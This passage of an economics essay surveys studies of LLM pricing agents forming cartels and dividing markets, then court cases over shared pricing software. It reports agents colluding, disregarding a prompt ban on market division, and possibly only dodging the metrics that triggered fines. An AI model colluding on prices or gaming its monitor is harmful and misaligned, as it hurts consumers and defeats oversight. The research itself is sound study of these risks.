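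As with a follower that matches quantities, an agent that leads such a rival does best to choose the cartel price.

However, GPT-5.2 often failed to form a cartel. Only two of Tran and Yu's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not clearly above the equilibrium level. Fish and colleagues ran the same model for longer. In their 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the equilibrium level to the full-cartel level.

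More reasoning did not always prevent the mistake the Gemini agents made. In one GPT-5.2 session, both firms charged about 2.56, well above the monopoly price of 1.92, for more than 90 periods. They earned 61% of their equilibrium profit. One agent planned to match any price below 2.55 and to return to 2.56 once its rival did. If either firm had cut to the monopoly price and the other had matched it, both would have earned about two and a half times as much.

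### The same prices with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu also trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the results of one training run per rival. The price index is 0 at equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Rival during training | Price index of the pair | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Does undercutting pay? |
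|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A rival that keeps undercutting | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

Both high-price pairs charge about 2.00, twice their cost, and earn about 1.5 times their equilibrium profit. But only the agents trained against the undercutting rival respond to a price cut.

The agents trained against a copying rival had learned that undercutting was unprofitable, because that rival always matched their price. They kept their prices high even against their own copies, which would not have responded to a cut. A firm that cut to 1.69 against such a copy would earn 0.44 per period instead of 0.33 for as long as the copy did not respond. Training against a rival that matches price cuts can therefore keep prices high even when the current rival would not respond.

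Some of Lee's settled markets may be held together in this way, but Lee did not force any agent to deviate. The records contain only the undercuts that agents chose to make, and we can infer little from these about how rivals would have reacted to larger ones.

Even the agents that responded did not enforce the cartel very reliably. The pair prevented profitable undercutting in only four of nine training runs. Its price was slightly above the monopoly level, so a cut of up to 5% was profitable even if the rival matched it.

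A price war would have stopped the rival's undercutting for a while, but no language model learned by itself to start one in response. The Qwen3-0.6B agents tried it at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses, which was too rare for training to reinforce. When Tran and Yu added price wars to the training, the agents learned to use them, though mostly in situations like those they had practised. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

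### Agents that can send messages

Communication might make it easier to agree on a punishment. Tran and Yu tested this in a different market, where two traders with private information about an asset can earn more if they both trade less. Each trader could send the other a short message every period. Traders running the open model Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80% of their messages, but none threatened to retaliate, and they did not respond to forced deviations.

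Other models may make better use of communication. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models communicated to collude.

A breakaway group of two or more agents would also have to coordinate, and neither Lee nor Tran and Yu tested whether agents can. Tran and Yu's two-agent markets are too small for such a group, and the agents in Lee's larger market cannot talk to each other. Two firms running the same model may behave alike, but they cannot commit to a joint plan.

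### Dividing markets between quantity-setting firms

Firms that sell several products can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studies two firms that choose how much to sell of each of two products. Each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product sold. In the main setting, each firm has a unit cost of 40 for one product and 50 for the other. Both firms use the same language model and play 50 rounds without communicating.

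Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, with each firm concentrating on the product it made more cheaply. In one run with GPT-4.1, the division was complete. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its equilibrium level. A full cartel would have reduced it to 67%.

No agent re-entered a market after leaving it. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood that re-entry would bring retaliation. But the agents may instead have overlooked the gain from re-entering. An agent that never re-enters also cannot find out how its rival would respond.

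A firm has fairly little to gain from re-entering its rival's market. If the firms divide the market like a full cartel, each sells 60 units of its cheaper product at a price of 70 and earns 1,800 per round. By also selling 20 units of the other product, a firm could earn 200 more in that round. If its rival then returned to equilibrium permanently, the firm's profit would fall to 1,444 per round. Re-entry is therefore profitable only for a firm with a discount factor below 0.36, compared with 0.53 for cheating in the standard two-firm quantity market.

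A firm would not gain from a leader-style deviation either. If it committed to its quantities of both products first and its rival played its best response, it would earn at most 1,625. The leader core is therefore non-empty, and the firms do not have to pay each other because each is the low-cost producer of one product. If both firms had a cost of 50 for each product, the leader would earn exactly its cartel share, as in the standard market.

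In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of different models. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how far a single firm dominated each product. The average grade was 3.0 for pairs of the same model and 3.2 for mixed pairs, so using different models did not prevent the firms from dividing the market.

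But a run can receive a high grade for collusion without high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that Lin and colleagues' agents often sold about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, the price is 57.50, below the equilibrium price of 63.33, and each firm earns slightly less than in equilibrium. Such a run would still receive the highest grade.

They also compared two ways to discourage market division. A written ban in the prompt barely changed the average grade (3.10 to 3.02), and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents became more specialised. A program that monitored the market and could warn firms, fine them 35–100% of their profit for the round, or suspend them lowered the average grade to 1.82 and cut the share of severe cases from 50% to 6%.

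Like the running costs in Zhao's model, the fines reduce the profit that the cartel's members can share. The agents mostly disregarded a written instruction, but they specialised much less once fines made specialising expensive. However, the fines were based on specialisation and market concentration, which also determined the grade. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid the behaviour that triggered fines without competing much harder.

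## Shared pricing software and evidence from real markets

The core assumes a joint plan and a clear distinction between members and outsiders, but the agents in these experiments have no contract and nobody to plan for them. Real sellers come closest to the core's assumptions when several of them buy pricing software from the same company, because the vendor knows who its clients are and can calculate prices for all of them. Researchers can rarely see which software a seller uses, so much of the evidence on prices comes from markets where they had to infer this.

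### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where self-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so the researchers had prices for the whole country from 2016 to 2018. They did not know which stations had bought the software.

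Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In a 2021 draft, they tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival, and found the week with the sharpest break in each measure. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe a later version with four measures, including reactions to oil prices and the weather. About 20% of stations met that test.

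Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands. A head office may subsidise software for all its stations, but conditions at a single station are unlikely to be the reason.

The 2021 draft reports these changes in margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices:

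| Stations in the local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all of them adopt, while the summary of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30%. The size of the effect differs between versions of the study, but in each version the effect appears when every station adopts.

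Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would need far more than a year to learn this if they set prices hourly, but commercial programs start with historical data and may learn faster.

Once both stations had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Part of this result may come from how the researchers identified adopters, since they counted faster reactions to rivals as one sign of adoption. That would not explain why stations reacted differently to cuts and increases.

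### One station outside

In a market with two stations, a single adopter has nobody to collude with, so it isn't surprising that margins stay the same. Markets with three stations provide better evidence about cartels that include only some firms. In the price-setting models above, when two of three firms price jointly, all three gain. If two adopters formed such a cartel, margins should rise even if the third station stayed out. In the 2024 study, margins rose only when all three stations adopted.

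One station without the software therefore seems to be enough to prevent coordination, much as cooperation ends under the gamma assumption when one firm leaves. A station that dropped the software would then lose the higher margin, so it would have no reason to drop it. But the study compares markets where all stations adopted the software with markets where not all did. It does not track stations that adopted the software and later dropped it, and its partial-adoption group can include markets where only one of three stations adopted.

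The result for a single adopter is also hard to reconcile with Brown and MacKay's model, in which both sellers' prices rise if only one gets faster software. The difference in speed between German stations may have been too small to affect prices.

A new manager or a change in company policy could also cause a break in a station's pricing. Random errors of this kind would probably make the effect look smaller. The data also do not show whose software a station used, which is a bigger problem for applying the core. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from a2i Systems. If both stations in a market used it, the vendor's own pricing rule could have raised their margins. If they used different programs, the programs would have had to learn from each other's prices, and the stations would have had no common plan. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any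 software firm or petrol brand in the study acted anticompetitively.

### Price wars and resets on Amazon

Repricing software can also make a market more competitive. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses e-commerce data to follow sellers that started using such software. Their prices fell by about 17% and market prices by about 10%.

Software companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted one. A seller that resets is a price leader rather than a leader-style deviator. Its rivals raise their prices too, then undercutting brings the price down until the next reset. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, so customers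 could pay as much as under a stable cartel even though the high price keeps collapsing. Such cycles were still rare in the data.

A 2025 study, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, finds that the effect may depend on how easily customers can compare products. Greater use of algorithms goes with higher prices where searching is easy and lower prices where it is hard. This is weaker evidence than Musolff's before-and-after comparison, because the study counts sellers as algorithm users if their prices closely track their competitors', and prices can also move together because the sellers' costs do.

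The Sling, a competition policy publication, points out that Amazon repricing tools are advertised as avoiding price wars, although they do not obviously share sensitive data. Most of the recent American lawsuits concern software that allegedly does share such data.

### What a shared vendor can supply

Hotels and landlords that use shared pricing software connect it to their booking or leasing systems, which gives the vendor current prices and vacancies that competitors cannot normally see. The software forecasts demand and recommends a price, which the client can accept or override. Lawyers call an illegal arrangement of this type a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub, its clients as the spokes and an agreement among the clients as the rim.

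Such a vendor can supply much of what the core assumes. It can coordinate prices without contact between clients, its customer list defines the membership, and its records show who deviates. The pooled data could also let the program adjust the remaining clients' prices soon after one client leaves. This would speed up punishment, but it would also give a potential leader the responsive followers it needs.

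Pooling data does not by itself produce cartel prices. A program that maximised each client's profit separately would recommend a best response to the others. To recommend the cartel price, a program would have to consider the effect on other clients. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker have shown that better forecasts can even make a cartel harder to sustain, because firms can see when undercutting would be most profitable.

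The software also does not provide payments between clients, so if the most profitable plan requires one hotel to keep more rooms empty than the others, the software cannot compensate it. It does not stop clients from leaving either, unless the vendor's contract makes this costly.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) shows in a laboratory experiment that the freedom to leave a shared pricing algorithm can undermine collusion. Human participants could let an algorithm that colludes with copies of itself set their prices. In one version of the experiment, prices were higher at first but fell in later games. Participants discouraged others from using the algorithm by repeatedly overriding it or deliberately undercutting its prices, which is ordinary cheating rather than a leader-style deviation.

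### The Atlantic City casino-hotels

The fullest judicial account of shared pricing software is the opinion in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued on 29 July 2026. Hotel guests had sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, the company that provides the pricing program Rainmaker. They allege that the hotels continuously sent Rainmaker private data on prices and occupancy, and that the program used the combined data to recommend room rates several times a day.

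The guests also allege that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. Both sides agree that the hotels could override the recommendation. According to the complaint, however, they needed special permission meant for "need and extreme circumstances" to do so, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs, who were hotel guests, use public figures to argue that the hotels stopped competing. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022, they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. An empty room costs a casino-hotel more than an ordinary hotel because it also loses gambling revenue. The plaintiffs therefore argue that at least one hotel should have cut its rates.

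A lower court had dismissed the case for lack of a "rim", noting that the hotels had signed up over fourteen years, that they could still set their own prices, and that the complaint did not show that Rainmaker pooled their data. The Third Circuit reversed. It held that the allegations, if true, make it plausible that the hotels agreed to fix prices, and that the guests need not explain how private software works before they have access to evidence about it. The court added that an agreement can be illegal even if its members do not always follow it, but that a claim may fail if they routinely depart from the recommendations.

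The court did not find that the hotels had colluded, and it said it was drawing no conclusions about how Rainmaker works. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) stresses that the decision does not make the software unlawful. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the decision is the first by a federal appeals court to let such a claim go past this stage. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Cendyn and hotels in Las Vegas.

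In the analysis of the core, a firm's gain from leaving threatens the cartel, but the court treated the hotels' alleged failure to take such a gain as a sign that they had an agreement.

### RealPage and apartment rents

The largest set of cases concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in August 2024 and later added several large landlords as defendants. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the company will stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and stop training its models on active leases. MLex's headline calls the court's May 2026 approval final, but its summary calls it preliminary. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align prices between competitors, according to ProPublica, and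 a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

Renters brought a separate class action. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.9 million, according to Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. The firm, which represents the renters, says the litigation continues. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The District of Columbia is pursuing its own case, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

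The settlement sum does not measure how much the software raised rents. A 2024 study by the economists Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence of both anticompetitive and procompetitive effects in apartment rentals. Software can raise rents by weakening competition, but it can also help landlords respond to changes in demand.

RealPage has said that landlords use its recommendations less than half the time and that fewer than 10% of US rental units use its software, according to Fortune's *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide* (2025). If the first figure is right, these landlords departed from its recommendations far more often than the casino-hotels allegedly departed from theirs. But a landlord that charges $10 less than the recommended rent has also rejected the recommendation, so a low acceptance rate does not show that the software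 had little influence. The software could also be used for a large share of the apartments in one neighbourhood, even if its national share is small.

### Looking for a firm that left to lead

To carry out a leader-style deviation from shared software, a large client would have to ignore the recommendations for a long time, hold its own prices and rely on the program to adjust its rivals' prices. Its records would show many more overrides than other clients' records, followed by changes in the rates recommended to those clients.

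The Third Circuit's opinion describes no such hotel. The alleged 90% acceptance rate doesn't rule one out if it is an average, because four hotels that accepted 98% of recommendations and a fifth that accepted 58% would also average 90%. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, is the one exception to the general pattern in the opinion. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose while the other hotels' fell. But a new hotel would normally take time to fill its rooms, and the guests allege that Hard Rock followed the recommendations too. The RealPage settlements don't help answer the question, because they ended claims without a trial that could establish how individual landlords behaved.

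The closest case comes from petrol retailing in Australia. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies Informed Sources, a platform through which the five largest retailers in Melbourne shared the prices of all their stations every 15 or 30 minutes. The platform did not recommend prices. The competition authority alleged that the platform helped the retailers coordinate, and Coles, one of the five, left it in April 2016 under a settlement.

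Coles could no longer follow its rivals' prices closely. Informed Sources sent people to record prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations every day, so the other four retailers could still see what Coles charged. Byrne and colleagues argue in a 2023 version of their paper that this asymmetry made Coles a price-setting leader.

| | Coles | The four other retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Up 5.9 cents per litre | Up 3.4 cents per litre |
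| Market share | Down 33% | Up 45% on average |
| Daily profit | Up 4% | Up 38–77% |

The departure therefore raised prices, although the authority had expected it to increase competition. This pattern matches Brown and MacKay's model of a slow leader and a fast follower.

All five retailers earned more after Coles left, so they cannot have been maximizing their joint profit before, and Coles's exit did not break up a full cartel. Coles also left as part of a legal settlement, not because it had calculated that leading would be profitable.

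Byrne and colleagues suggest why no retailer had left the platform earlier, even though leaving would have been slightly profitable. In their two-firm model, when one firm leaves, the firm that stays gains four and a half times as much, so each would rather wait for the other to leave.
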